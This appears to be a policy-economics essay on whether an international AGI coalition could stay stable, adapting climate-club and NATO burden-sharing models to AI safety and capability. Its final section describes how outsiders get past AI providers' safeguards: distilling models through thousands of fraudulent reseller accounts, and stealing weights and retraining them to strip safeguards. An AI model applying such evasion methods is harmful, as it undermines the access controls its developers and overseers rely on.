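Nordhaus calls his tariff an external penalty because it uses trade, which is unrelated to the problem the club exists to solve. He gives the example of a whaling treaty whose members put duties on imports from a country that breaks it. Countries value trade so much that threatening even a small part of it can produce a lot of cooperation. But imposing the penalty is a separate decision that members have to make each time, and they may not want to. The penalty also puts the trading system at risk, and Nordhaus warns that countries should adopt his club only if the climate benefits justify that risk.

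In Buchanan's swimming pool example, members don't need to penalize non-members because they can keep them out. API access to an AGI coalition's models would work the same way, since outsiders would have no account unless someone gave them one. MacAskill's plan includes both exclusive benefits and penalties. The founders' share of profits comes from the project itself, but cutting off trade in AI products with countries not in good standing is much closer to Nordhaus's tariff on non-members.

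Protecting the climate provides no benefit reserved for members, so climate economists have tried to create one. In *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* (Gersbach, Hummel and Winkler, 2021), each country pays an initial fee into a fund, which invests the money. Every period, the fund refunds part of it to members in proportion to the emissions they have cut, with some rescaling. According to the paper, the right refunds can make countries both join and keep their promises for as long as the treaty runs. The stability test covers only membership, not whether members keep their promises.

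Members can also pay outsiders to contribute. Dutta and Mateen add payments for larger cuts to the baseline model, which raises the size of the club from three to about half of all countries. For ten states, the total contribution rises from 16 units to 55, compared with 100 under full cooperation, and no state is worse off than without payments. If outsiders can make payments too, and countries announce them one after another, the only equilibrium is the best outcome for the world. MacAskill's offer to outsiders in good standing is a deal of this kind.

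Dutta and Mateen cite a report that the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries cut emissions, had received only $9.3 billion by October 2023, although estimates of the need run to trillions. An AGI coalition could perhaps do better, because part of what it offered would be access to models, which would cost it less to provide than it is worth to recipients. This is a guess, and no project has tried it.

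*Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* suggests using rewards first and punishment later. In its simulations, rewards work best while few are cooperating, and punishment becomes useful once cooperation has reached a certain level. According to the paper, climate negotiators probably could not follow this advice, because punishment is so hard to arrange between states.

### What happened when governments tried

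The best case for the theory is the Montreal Protocol, which bans trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with non-members and has since been joined by every member of the United Nations. *Earth stewardship* attributes its success partly to the threat of restricting trade. On that view, each country would have preferred to defect without the threat, but with it each preferred to cooperate as long as most others did. An amendment to the protocol also covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), greenhouse gases that the Kyoto Protocol tried and failed to limit. Barrett thinks the amendment has a good chance of succeeding because the Montreal Protocol has a trade measure and Kyoto did not.

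Although this is only one comparison, it is more informative than the Protocol's overall record because it keeps the gases the same and changes the treaty. The FAO could explain the overall record without the trade ban.

The Climate Club took its name from Nordhaus's idea but left out the penalty for outsiders. The leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, founded it in December 2022, and it opened fully a year later with 36 members. It works on cleaner heavy industry, mostly by comparing policies and setting common standards. Countries lose little by staying out and commit to little by joining, so the club's size is weak evidence that exclusive benefits can enlarge a coalition.

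The European Union has done nearly the opposite with its carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM), a charge on imports of steel, cement and a few other products based on the carbon released in making them. At first importers only had to report emissions, but the charge has applied to goods imported since January 2026. The EU introduced it mainly so that foreign producers would face the same carbon price as European ones. But *How to navigate the EU's CBAM trilemma* describes a second aim, a "*de facto* climate club", because EU institutions have repeatedly said they hope to prompt other countries to adopt equally strict policies. If a government prices carbon at home, that price can be deducted from the charge, so the government keeps money that would otherwise go to Europe.

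Models give little reason to expect that carbon charges on imports will persuade many countries to join a climate coalition. Nordhaus found that charges based on carbon content did little to increase participation compared with his uniform tariff. Most emissions do not come from making exported goods. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of its electricity, so other countries' carbon charges on imports would barely affect its coal-fired power stations. In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) calculated the best possible border taxes in a model of 18 industries and 19 countries and regions, and found that even these would remove only 3.4% of the excess emissions that free-riding causes. One reason is that the taxes are based on averages for a whole industry in a country, so a foreign factory that cleans up its own production pays no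 less.

The same model gives far better results when countries use trade taxes as a threat. A club started by the EU alone achieves about a third of the best possible cut in emissions, while one started by the EU, the United States and China together achieves 68%. Every country joins in both cases, so none pays the penalty.

No group of governments has built such a club, but economists are still proposing them. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (April 2026) tries to design one that complies with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules.

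### Retaliation and penalties that hurt the penaliser

Outsiders may retaliate against the tariffs. Nordhaus assumed that they would not, and proposed changing international trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation. Barrett objected that the trading system rests on reciprocity, so countries should expect retaliation. He pointed to the EU's decision to bring international aviation under its climate rules. The United States, China, India and others threatened to retaliate as soon as the law took effect, and the EU suspended it. Current law is also an obstacle, because WTO members normally have to treat all their trading partners alike. Dutta and Mateen cite this as a reason to prefer payments to tariffs.

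Farrokhi and Lashkaripour offer the most direct answer, because in their model outsiders can retaliate with their own trade taxes and every country still joins the club. The highest carbon price that every country will accept depends on who founds the club. It is $53 per ton if the founders are the EU and the United States, and $89 if China is also a founder. The founders' market must be large enough that outsiders lose more than they can inflict on members. This is consistent with the aviation case, in which the EU acted alone against most of the world's large economies. It also suggests that an AGI coalition without China could face an outsider with considerable power to retaliate.

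*Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) proposes a climate club that relies on a small core, with only the United States and the EU in the inner tier. Countries in the outer tier avoid tariffs by pricing carbon at a fixed fraction of the inner tier's average. When the inner tier raises its price, the outer tier must raise its own to stay exempt, so each ton of emissions that the inner tier cuts leads to further cuts elsewhere. In Iverson's model, the world cuts emissions four and a half times as much as it would without coordination.

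Pinelopi Goldberg, a former chief economist of the World Bank, raised different objections in the discussion with Nordhaus and Barrett. Governments often use tariffs for geopolitical purposes, and she doubted that they could keep tariffs separate from geopolitics. She also feared that tariffs would badly hurt poorer countries such as Bangladesh and Egypt, although some of them barely pollute. Nordhaus would exempt the poorest countries until they reach middle income. The 2026 proposal goes further. Developing countries that emit little would face lower tariffs and have until 2055 to reach net-zero emissions, but the largest emitters would get no such concessions.

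The members also have to agree on what to demand of one another. The Niskanen Center's *potential challenges to a climate club* describes this as harder than agreeing on a carbon price at home, which is already hard. In Nordhaus's model, the best price differs widely between regions. If climate damage is $25 per ton, South Africa would do best with a price of $9, China with $14, the United States with $28 and the EU with $38. Still, every region would prefer a modest price to no agreement.

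Penalties can also hurt the countries that impose them. European sanctions on Russian energy companies are likely to raise energy prices in Europe too, so outsiders may doubt a threat of such sanctions just as they would doubt a threat to dissolve a treaty. Nordhaus argues that a small tariff avoids this problem because foreign sellers bear part of it by lowering their prices, which leaves the country that charges it better off. Dutta and Mateen are less sure. They write that economists disagree about the effects of tariffs, and that different models of the recent American tariffs predict anything from large gains to large losses for the United States.

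An AGI coalition that refused access to an outsider would lose a paying customer and collect no tariff, but it would free computing power for its members. The threat to refuse would be easy to believe if the models were running at full capacity, because the coalition would lose almost nothing by refusing. If capacity were idle, every refusal would mean lost income, and some members would want to make an exception.

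## What happens when one project yields both private capability and public safety?

In the models so far, a coalition produced a public good for everyone and offered its members a separate benefit, such as exemption from a tariff. AI research may produce the public good and the private benefit together. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, call this "safety-capability entanglement": some important safety measures also make AI more capable, and others need advanced AI to work at all. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both less dangerous and more useful to whoever runs it.

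Economists call an activity a joint product if it yields both a public benefit and a private or club benefit. *The Comparative Static Properties of the Impure Public Good Model* (Cornes and Sandler, 1994) uses the term "impure public good" for the same idea. The theory began with military alliances.

### What NATO members got for their money

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, treated the deterrence that NATO provides as a public good for its members, because a force that deters an attack on one ally can usually deter an attack on another at little extra cost. They expected large members to pay more than their share. Suppose Big Atlantis would buy ten divisions if it were alone and Little Atlantis would buy four. Once they are allies and Big Atlantis has its ten, an eleventh is worth less to Little Atlantis than it costs, so Little Atlantis buys none. (The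 result is less extreme if Little Atlantis spends some of what it saves on defence.)

Among 14 NATO members in 1964, larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence, with a rank correlation of 0.49 (1 would be a perfect match). The United States spent 9.0% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Portugal, the second-smallest economy, spent 7.7%, more than any member except the United States. Olson and Zeckhauser mention that Portugal was mobilising troops against the independence movement in Angola, and that this mobilisation had nothing to do with NATO but may have added to its strength. The mobilisation probably explains much of the 7.7%.

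Private benefits of this kind give each ally a reason to maintain larger forces, which brings the alliance's total closer to what would be best for it. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that allies who distrust one another may be better armed, though worse coordinated. *Reconsidering publicness in alliance defence expenditures* (2010) argues that defence spending provides public benefits if allies have common interests and are committed to one another, and private benefits otherwise.

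Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, turned this into a general model in which each unit of a good gives its buyer a fixed amount of private benefit and everyone a fixed amount of public benefit. In the standard public-goods model, people usually contribute less when others contribute more. With such joint products, they may contribute more if the private benefit becomes more valuable as the public one grows, so a bigger group need not mean more free-riding. Cornes and Sandler describe the private benefit as having "a privatising role, not unlike the establishment of property rights". AI might work this way, since access to a powerful model is worth more if the model is safe, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

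NATO's change of strategy provided a test. In the 1960s it relied mainly on nuclear weapons, which deterred attacks on every ally. Under the doctrine of "flexible response", which Cornes and Sandler date to 1973, European members had to be ready to meet a conventional attack with conventional troops. Troops are a more private good than nuclear deterrence because they are spread more thinly when an ally lengthens the front, and the country that owns them can send them elsewhere. The theory therefore predicted that when others spent more, allies would cut their own spending less, or even raise it. Cornes and Sandler report that James Murdoch and Sandler found strong support for this among nine allies, though Sandler was testing a theory he had helped to develop. *Coalition Formation and the Ancillary Benefits of Climate Policy* (Finus and Rübbelke, 2008) summarises a later study of ten allies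 by Murdoch and Sandler, in which the joint-product model fitted the data better than the pure public good model, although each ally still seemed to choose its spending for itself.

How well the smaller allies do also depends on which indicators are used. *Free riding in NATO after the Rise of Russia* (Pedersen, Ohrt and Svendsen, 2023) reports that they performed relatively well while NATO's debate focused on output indicators, and examines whether a return to input indicators has made them underperformers again.

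The NATO studies measure how much members spend, so they provide little evidence about how many states would join an alliance. The private benefits in NATO also came from each country's own spending. Portugal, for example, could send only its own troops to Angola. An AGI coalition, by contrast, would give every member access to models that all of them had paid for.

### Private benefits that do not depend on joining

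Climate policy has private benefits too. A country that burns less coal gets cleaner air, whatever other countries do. Finus and Rübbelke cite estimates that, in the United States, these benefits are worth 0.07 to 6.67 times the benefit from slower climate change. They asked whether such benefits would make climate coalitions larger and concluded that they mostly would not.

One of their models uses the same costs and benefits as the ten-state model above, but each state also gets a private benefit from its own contribution. This private benefit adds the same amount to a state's payoff whether it stays in the coalition or leaves, so it cancels out of the stability condition. Every state contributes more than before, but the coalition still has at most three members.

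In another of their models, private benefits make the coalition smaller. In the earlier example, where a unit costs 8.5 and is worth 1 to every state, contributing was worthwhile only with nine members. If each contributor also gets a private benefit of 3, six members are enough. A seventh would free-ride, so the stable coalition shrinks from nine to six.

An AI safety measure that improves a country's own hospitals or power grid would have the same effect as cleaner air. It would encourage the country to do more safety work but not to join a coalition. To attract members, the private benefit must be one that a state loses when it leaves.

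### An AGI project in numbers

The ten-state model can be adapted to a project whose capability only members share. This version is an illustration made for this text, not a published result. Each unit of effort by any state gives every state added safety worth b. A unit of effort by a member also gives every member capability worth g. An outsider gains capability worth g per unit, but only from its own effort. Contributing q units costs cq²/2, as before.

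Let s be the public share, meaning the fraction of the benefit of one more unit that outsiders receive too:

s = b/(b + g)

If s is 1, the project produces only safety. If s is 0.5, one more unit of effort gives each member as much value in capability as in safety.

By the same reasoning as in the original model, an outsider contributes (b + g)/c and each member of a coalition of n contributes n times as much. Effort is measured in units of (b + g)/c and payoffs in units of (b + g)²/c.

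Suppose one member leaves a coalition of n:

- It now contributes 1 unit instead of n, which saves it (n² − 1)/2.
- Its own contribution falls by n − 1, and the n − 1 remaining members each contribute 1 unit less. The total falls by 2(n − 1), which costs the leaver 2s(n − 1) in safety.
- It used to share the capability from n² units and now has only the capability from its own single unit. This costs it (1 − s)(n² − 1).

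The member stays if it would lose at least as much as it would save:

2s(n − 1) + (1 − s)(n² − 1) ≥ (n² − 1)/2

Dividing by n − 1 and rearranging gives

(2s − 1)(n + 1) ≤ 4s.

If s is 0.5 or less, the left side is zero or negative, so the condition holds for any n. No member of a coalition of any size wants to leave, every outsider wants to join, and all states end up inside. If s is greater than 0.5, the largest stable coalition has

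n = (2s + 1)/(2s − 1)

members, rounded down. With s = 1 this gives three, the limit in the original model.

As a check, the formula gives a coalition of five when s = 0.75. A member of a coalition of five would save 12 by leaving but lose 6 in safety and 6 in capability, so it is indifferent and, by the usual assumption, stays. A member of a coalition of six would save 17.5 by leaving and lose only 16.25, so it leaves.

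The last column of the table assumes a world of ten states that have all joined, in which each gets 50 by staying.

| Public share s | Largest stable coalition | What one of ten members would get by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 81.5 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 61.3 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 49.1 |
| 0.55 | 21 | 45.1 |
| 0.5 or less | No limit | 41 or less |

In the earlier model, the benefit v needed to hold the coalition together grew with roughly the square of the membership. Here the exclusive benefit grows that fast by itself, because a larger coalition has more contributors, each member contributes more, and all of them share the result. If capability makes up at least half of the benefit, a member that leaves loses at least as much as it saves.

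MacAskill's nine founders would stay together in this model if s were 0.625 or less. An AGI project may well meet that condition, but this would be hard to establish because s depends on how much governments value a little more safety compared with a little more capability. Small errors in estimating s also change the size limit a lot. The limit is 11 members if s is 0.6, but 21 if s is 0.55.

### What the formula assumes

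The formula assumes that any number of members can use the capability without leaving less for the others. If members had to divide it equally, each would get only as much capability as its own effort produced. The model would then match Finus and Rübbelke's, and the limit would be three members for any s. Real computing power falls between these two cases.

Outsiders are also assumed to get none of the coalition's capability. Any part that leaks to them counts as public, which raises s and lowers the limit.

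The model assumes that the states are alike, although in practice the United States would probably bring far more capability than the other members. It also assumes that members maximise their joint benefit, that each does what the coalition decides, and that more effort makes the world safer.

### If more capability makes the world less safe

Now suppose each unit of effort also creates a risk that harms every state, inside or outside the coalition. The harm per unit is r, so the net public benefit per unit is b − r instead of b.

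If the public benefit b is 3 and the private benefit g is 1, then without the risk s is 0.75 and at most five states can hold together. If the risk r is 1.5, the net public benefit is 1.5, s falls to 0.6 and the limit rises to eleven. The limit rises because the project does less good for outsiders, which leaves them less to free-ride on. A coalition's size is therefore not evidence that it makes the world safer.

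If r is 3.5, each unit does more harm than good to outsiders, and each of them loses 0.5. A member still gains 0.5, because it bears the same loss but also gets capability worth 1. Suppose four of the world's ten states form a coalition. The first unit they produce gives the four members a total gain of 2 and the six outsiders a total loss of 3. The four would produce it even though the world would be better off without it.

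No member would want to leave this coalition, and outsiders would want to join, just as countries join a customs union to escape its tariff. If all ten joined, the same unit would be worth 5 to them and harm nobody outside. Having many members would then be useful in itself, because a coalition counts only the harm it does to its own members.

In the model, risk is proportional to effort, which is probably too simple. A project might be quite safe for years and then reach a level of capability at which one more step would be dangerous. The members would then have to stop, and the incentives for stopping differ from the incentives for joining or paying.

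### Joining without paying

A state can join to gain access to AGI and then contribute as little as possible to safety. The public share of the project's benefits does not affect this temptation.

If all ten states are in the coalition and s = 0.5, each gets 50 and would get 41 by leaving, so all want to stay. But a member that quietly contributed 1 unit instead of 10 would get 90.5, the same as a cheat gets in the original model. In a coalition of n members, this kind of cheating gains a member (n − 1)²/2, whatever s is. The cheat still gets the capability that others produce, so the prospect of more capability doesn't make it contribute.

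*Overlapping Climate Clubs under Transaction Costs* (Silva and Yamaguchi, 2018) describes a similar conflict in a model of countries that share research on cutting emissions. Only members benefit from the shared research, but every country benefits from the lower emissions. If each member decides its own effort and no money changes hands, a club of all countries can hold, provided that working together causes little friction. Transfers between members lead each one to consider what its research is worth to the others, so they do more. But a country can then gain by leaving, because it still benefits from the lower emissions. Even without friction, the stable club then has only twelve members in a world of 173 to 204 countries. In the three-country version with very little friction, the world does better if the club bans transfers, because having every country inside is worth more than the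 lost effort.

The simplest remedy is to make access depend on contributions. In the ten-state example with s = 0.5, the capability that a cheat gets from the other nine members is worth 45, and cheating gains it 40.5. If the coalition cuts off that capability whenever it catches a cheat, it would need to catch at least nine cheats out of ten to make cheating unprofitable. A longer ban would work with fewer inspections. If s were 0.6, the ten states would still want to stay together, but the capability a caught cheat would lose would be worth only 36. Even certain detection would not make cheating unprofitable unless the ban took away more than that.

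### Sharing the bill

Olson and Zeckhauser proposed that an alliance should share the cost of each additional unit instead of leaving each member to pay for its own. NATO already did this for common pipelines and supply depots, which it called infrastructure. Members negotiated what percentage each would pay. The shares below come from Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1960.

| | Share of members' income | Share of military spending | Share of infrastructure costs |
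|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63% | 74% | 37% |
| Germany | 7.9% | 3.7% | 13.8% |
| Denmark | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Norway | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.2% |

Larger members spent a larger share of their income on the military but a smaller share on infrastructure, where the rank correlation between income and the share spent was −0.54. Cost-sharing could explain the difference, but so could private benefits to the host countries. The facilities were all in continental Europe, the hosts eventually owned them, and building them brought in foreign currency. Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledge these benefits but consider cost-sharing more important.

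Suppose an AGI coalition has ten identical members, and each pays a tenth of the cost of any safety research the project does. A unit of research is worth as much to each member as before, but each now pays only a tenth of the price, so each wants the same amount of research as the coalition as a whole. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested a version of this for NATO, in which each country would pay a fixed percentage of the defence budget and the total would be left open. A country with a 10% share would then get ten dollars' worth of defence for every dollar it paid.

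A single project with a common budget could pay for most safety research in this way. It would be harder to share the burden of duties that fall on individual governments, such as guarding a data centre, policing their own companies or reporting a secret training run. The coalition could reimburse a government's expenses, but it could not make up for the embarrassment of reporting its own ministry.

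Common budgets also need a rule for deciding how much to spend. Olson and Zeckhauser's solution requires each member's share of the cost to match its share of the benefit. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States could set most budgets alone. Suppose it paid 52% of the costs, in line with its votes, but received only 30% of the members' benefit from safety. If costs rise as in the model, it would choose 30/52, or about 58%, of the amount of safety that would be best for the members together. The other members could ask for the founding treaty to set a minimum safety budget that only a two-thirds vote could lower.

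A very large member might also pay for safety without any agreement. Blomquist and colleagues use Olson's term "privileged group" for states that gain enough from a public good to provide it whether or not others contribute. The United States could play that role in AI safety, much as Big Atlantis does in defence. Smaller members would then have little reason to pay. Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately could also worsen the race between them.

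### Holding back

Some of the most useful contributions to safety are decisions not to act, such as not training a dangerous model. Suppose a member of a ten-state coalition considers a secret project. The project would raise that state's payoff by 3, but its risk would lower the payoff of all ten states, including that one, by 1 each. The state would gain 2 overall, while the coalition as a whole would lose 7. If all ten states ran such projects, each would lose 7 (3 − 10 = −7).

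Access to the coalition's models could help by making a rival project less valuable. If a state already has better models through the coalition, its own might be worth only 0.5 to it. Since the harm it risks is still 1, it would rather not build them. This argument doesn't work for a state that wants AI under its sole control, for example because it fears being cut off.

Access does much less to restrain the coalition itself. Suppose a coalition of five, in a world of 50 states, could delay a new model by a year. Each member would lose capability worth 5, and every state in the world would gain 2 from the lower risk. The members together would lose 25 and gain 10, so they would vote against the delay, although the lower risk would be worth 100 to the world. Members that joined for the capability have the most to lose from a pause. More money for safety research would not change their votes.

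The voting rule can matter a great deal in such cases. If a pause needs a majority, the members keenest on capability can block it. If *continuing* needs a majority or a positive finding of safety, as in the facility that Hausenloy and colleagues propose, the project stops by default. MacAskill's kill switches go further by letting any one of the nine founders stop the data centres. A single founder could then protect everyone from a reckless majority, but it could also threaten to use its switch unless it got a larger share of the profits. Requiring three founders to act together would make such threats harder to carry out, but one or two founders who correctly saw a danger could no longer stop the project.

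## Can frontier AI capability be kept from outsiders?

The formula for the largest stable coalition is based on the assumption that outsiders get none of the capability members build. Some of it will probably leak, though, through spies, former employees or rivals who imitate the coalition's models. Climate economists have studied a similar problem, in which countries share clean energy research with each other and try to keep the results from outsiders.

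### Clubs that share research

Carraro and Siniscalco (1995), in *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, proposed tying a climate treaty, which countries want to leave, to a joint research agreement, which they want to stay in. A country that stopped cutting its emissions would then lose the shared technology. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage* explains that the wish to get the excludable benefit can offset the temptation to free-ride on the public one.

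In Carraro and Siniscalco's 1997 model, outsiders get none of the members' technology. El-Sayed and Rubio (2013) write in *Sharing R&D Investments in Cleaner Technologies to Mitigate Climate Change* that each country in the model has one firm, all the firms sell in a single world market, and research lowers both their emissions and their production costs. In a numerical example, every country joins the coalition, but Rubio (2015) points out in *Sharing R&D Investments in Breakthrough Technologies to Control Climate Change* that Carraro and Siniscalco did not calculate how much the countries gain by joining.

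Their review of the field the same year was more cautious. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, wrote that the link helps when few innovations reach outsiders. They also noted that members might not want everyone in, because shared technology lets members' firms undercut their competitors, and this advantage shrinks as more countries get it. Beyond some size, members do better by turning newcomers away, so a few countries stay outside although they would like to join.

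*Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* (Barrett, 2006) starts from the opposite assumption, that research on a technology that could end emissions altogether is a public good. Hoel and de Zeeuw (2009), in *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?*, summarise the argument. Once the technology exists, adopting it costs a country more than that country gains from its own adoption, so countries will adopt it only as a group. The ten states that could each supply a unit costing 8.5 and worth 1 to each of them face the same problem, and the result is the same. Many countries may join an agreement, but only when joining makes them little better off. Barrett found an exception for technologies with increasing returns to scale.

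Hoel and de Zeeuw objected that research also makes adoption cheaper. The following numbers illustrate their argument but are not from their paper. Ten countries can each adopt a clean technology, and each adoption is worth 1 to every country. Without research, adopting costs 5. If the countries together spend M on research that anyone can use, the cost falls to 100/(M + 20). If each country spends 8, M is 80 and adopting costs 1. Every country is then willing to adopt on its own, and each ends up with 10 − 8 − 1 = 1.

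A coalition of six can do slightly better by itself. It spends about 4.5 on research and adopts at a cost of about 4.1, which leaves each member with 1.17 and gives each outsider 6. If one member left, the other five would get only 0.06 each by carrying on, so they would go back to the arrangement in which everyone spends 8 and gets 1. The threat to dissolve the agreement is therefore believable, and because the leaver would lose 0.17, it stays. The average country gets 3.1, about three times as much as without a coalition.

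### Between a club good and a public good

Rubio studied technologies between a club good and a public good. In his model, γ (gamma) is leakage, the fraction of the members' research that outsiders can use. If γ is 0, the technology is a club good, and if γ is 1, it is a public good. Members pool all their research. If the research a country can use adds up to 1, it has a breakthrough and can produce energy without emissions. He worked through an example with ten countries and a leakage of 0.05.

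| Damage per unit of emissions | Members of the stable coalition | Each country's gain from full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 6 | about 0.2% |
| 0.107 | 10 | 23.2% |
| 0.25 | 10 | 58.8% |

Every country joins the coalition when cooperation is most valuable, the reverse of the small-coalition paradox. With damage of 0.25, each of the ten members does 0.1 units of research. A country that left could use only a twentieth of the others' research, so it would do about 0.18 units itself and still not reach the breakthrough. It would spend more on research, produce less energy and suffer from its own pollution.

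The reason is that members gain nothing from further research once their total reaches 1, so each new member reduces the work left for the rest. In the ten-state model, by contrast, each new member made everyone contribute more, which made leaving more tempting. In a similar model by El-Sayed and Rubio with no such endpoint, a coalition has at most six members, however many countries exist, and the number drops to three as leakage increases. If members only have to share their results and can each decide how much research to do, every country joins, but the agreement achieves little.

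Rubio's proof requires γ, which measures leakage, to be below about 0.68 when there are ten countries, though he expects the result to hold more widely. Below that limit, more leakage has the odd effect of making the full coalition stable at lower levels of damage. At γ = 1 the argument fails because outsiders then have the same technology as members.

Whether an AGI project has an end point depends on what governments want from it. If they only want a system that can do people's work, the project ends once they have one. But if each later improvement is worth as much as the last, there is no end point, and the models in which coalitions are small are the better guide. MacAskill expects progress to continue after AGI and perhaps to speed up, so I lean towards the second case.

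Simulations of actual countries also give mixed results for climate technology. Rubio lists three studies in which adding a technology agreement can increase participation and two that are more pessimistic.

### Adding leakage to the formula

The illustration in the previous section had no finish line, and it needs only a small change. Outsiders already received the public share s of the benefit. Suppose they also get a fraction γ of the members' capability. That part is now as public as safety is, so the public share becomes

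s + γ(1 − s).

Suppose safety makes up 40% of the benefit (s = 0.4), and a coalition of any size is stable without leakage. The table shows what happens as more of the capability leaks. The last column shows the same for a project in which safety makes up only 20% of the benefit.

| Leakage γ | Public share, if s = 0.4 | Largest stable coalition, if s = 0.4 | Largest stable coalition, if s = 0.2 |
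|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | No limit | No limit |
| 1/6 | 0.5 | No limit | No limit |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 21 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.75 | 0.85 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

When s is 0.4, a coalition of any size can hold together if no more than a sixth of its capability leaks to outsiders. MacAskill's nine founders could hold together with leakage of up to 37.5%. If half leaks, the coalition can have at most six members. Even a project that did nothing for safety (s = 0) would face a size limit if more than half of its capability leaked.

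The outcome therefore depends on γ, which nobody has measured for AI. Capability can leak in at least five ways, which differ in what leaks and what the copier must still supply.

| Route | What the outsider gets | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | A large set of the model's answers | Chips for training, a good model to start from, skilled engineers, a way to reach the model |
| Theft of weights | The whole model | Chips to run it |
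| Movement of staff and ideas | Methods, and knowledge of what failed | Chips for training, data |
| Independent rediscovery | At most, the news that something works | Chips, data, researchers |
| Open-weight release | The whole model, legally | Chips to run it |

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. An outsider can distill somebody else's model by sending it many questions and training on the answers. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* explains that the outsider doesn't need the source code or the weights.

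Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, does not sell access to them in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. They bought access from resellers, who open a new account whenever Anthropic closes one. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

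API access is therefore harder to restrict to coalition members than it first seemed. The provider can close any account, but it can exclude outsiders only if it knows who is using each one.

On 8 September three US security agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, warned of "aggressive, industrial-scale distillation" by Chinese companies. By then Anthropic had counted seven laboratories doing this. At the end of the month OpenAI accused Moonshot of the same thing (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, in IBTimes UK, reports that OpenAI had found related activity by more than 15,000 users since July and traced a core group to people linked to Moonshot.

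China calls the American claims unfounded and describes distillation as common practice. Moonshot has denied building its models this way. The accusers also have something to gain. Anthropic supports restrictions on chip exports to China and presents distillation as a reason for them, since it wants people to see Chinese progress as partly borrowed. It attributed each campaign using technical records that it has not published, such as network addresses and details of the requests. I doubt that the American companies made up their reports of tens of thousands of fake accounts. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the American disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI.

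Defences seem to work to some extent, though the figures here are Anthropic's own. In October the company announced that new safeguards had reduced the data that copiers collect by about 90% to 99%, according to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks, says Anthropic* (2026). The safeguards mainly protect Claude's reasoning, the working that a model produces before it answers, which is especially useful for training. Anthropic says they wrongly flag less than 0.1% of innocent cases.

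If distillation matters a lot, Chinese models should fall further behind once the safeguards have been in place for a while. However, IBTimes UK repeats reports from anonymous sources that DeepSeek and Moonshot switched to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was easier to copy. No public evidence confirms this. A coalition with one project and one set of defences would at least not have a less protected competitor that outsiders could copy instead.

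Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers direct distillation attacks fairly simple to block but sees no easy way to stop companies that buy records of other people's conversations with a model. Those conversations are genuine, so the model's owner has nothing suspicious to detect.

A copier that uses distillation still needs chips, both to train its own model and, according to Anthropic, to run the copying at scale. It has to wait until the model is available to somebody who can be bribed or impersonated. It learns only what the model does for its users, so it can't copy a model that the coalition keeps for its own researchers. Of the five routes, distillation is the one a coalition could restrict most by limiting access, but its members joined to get that access.

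### Theft, departures and rediscovery

Weights are far more valuable to steal. They are the numbers a model learns in training, and the largest models have about a trillion of them. At one or two bytes each, they take up one or two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. A thief gets the whole model at once and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The thief needs only enough chips to run the model, not to train it, and pays only for computing.

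How much a thief gains therefore depends on how many chips it has. A state with very few chips could run a stolen AGI system for its intelligence service but could not offer it to every hospital and factory. It would gain most of the model's military value but only a small part of its economic value. I think this difference matters because a single γ can't represent it.

Stolen weights also go out of date. A thief has the model as it was on the day of the theft and must break in again to get the next one, unless it can improve the stolen model on its own. A system that can do AI research would help with that.

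MacAskill's idea of giving each founder only a part of the encrypted weights would make stored copies much harder to steal. But somebody has to put the parts together before the model can run, so the data centres where it runs remain vulnerable to theft.

Even without taking any files, an engineer who leaves remembers which training methods worked and, just as usefully, which expensive experiments failed. California, home to several leading AI companies, protects trade secrets but does not enforce most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. A coalition could impose much stricter rules, as governments do for nuclear weapons work, but it would lose recruits, and its research would slow if its teams could not talk freely to one another.

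A rival with few resources gains less from learning the coalition's training methods than from getting its model weights, because it would still need to do a training run, and the coalition hopes to have the largest ones. But a country with tens of thousands of advanced chips and good engineers is mostly missing the methods, so learning them would help it nearly as much as getting the weights.

Patents are an alternative to secrecy. A patent makes an invention public but lets its owner forbid others to use it. Greaker and Hjort (2023), in *International cooperation on the environment*, propose a club whose members pool their patents on green technology and share the income. Patents are weak against a hostile government because that government's own courts would have to enforce them.

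Independent rediscovery happens when outsiders reach the same results later through their own research, without any leak. In the formula this is the outsider's own effort and does not count towards γ, but it affects membership in much the same way, because it makes what the coalition offers less valuable.

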